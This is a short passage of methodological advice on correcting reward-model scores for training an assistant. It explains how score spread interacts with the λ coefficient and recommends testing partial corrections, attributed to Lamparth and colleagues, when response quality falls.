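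The designer should also report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction. If a correction halves every gap between scores, the reward model ranks responses as before, but the effect on training is the same as doubling λ. A feature might then change less only because the assistant learned less from the reward.

If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying partial corrections, such as a quarter, half and three-quarters of the full one. If any of these improves quality over the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too large. If none does, the correction is probably removing credit for something useful, and the designer should go back to the padding and content series to find out what.
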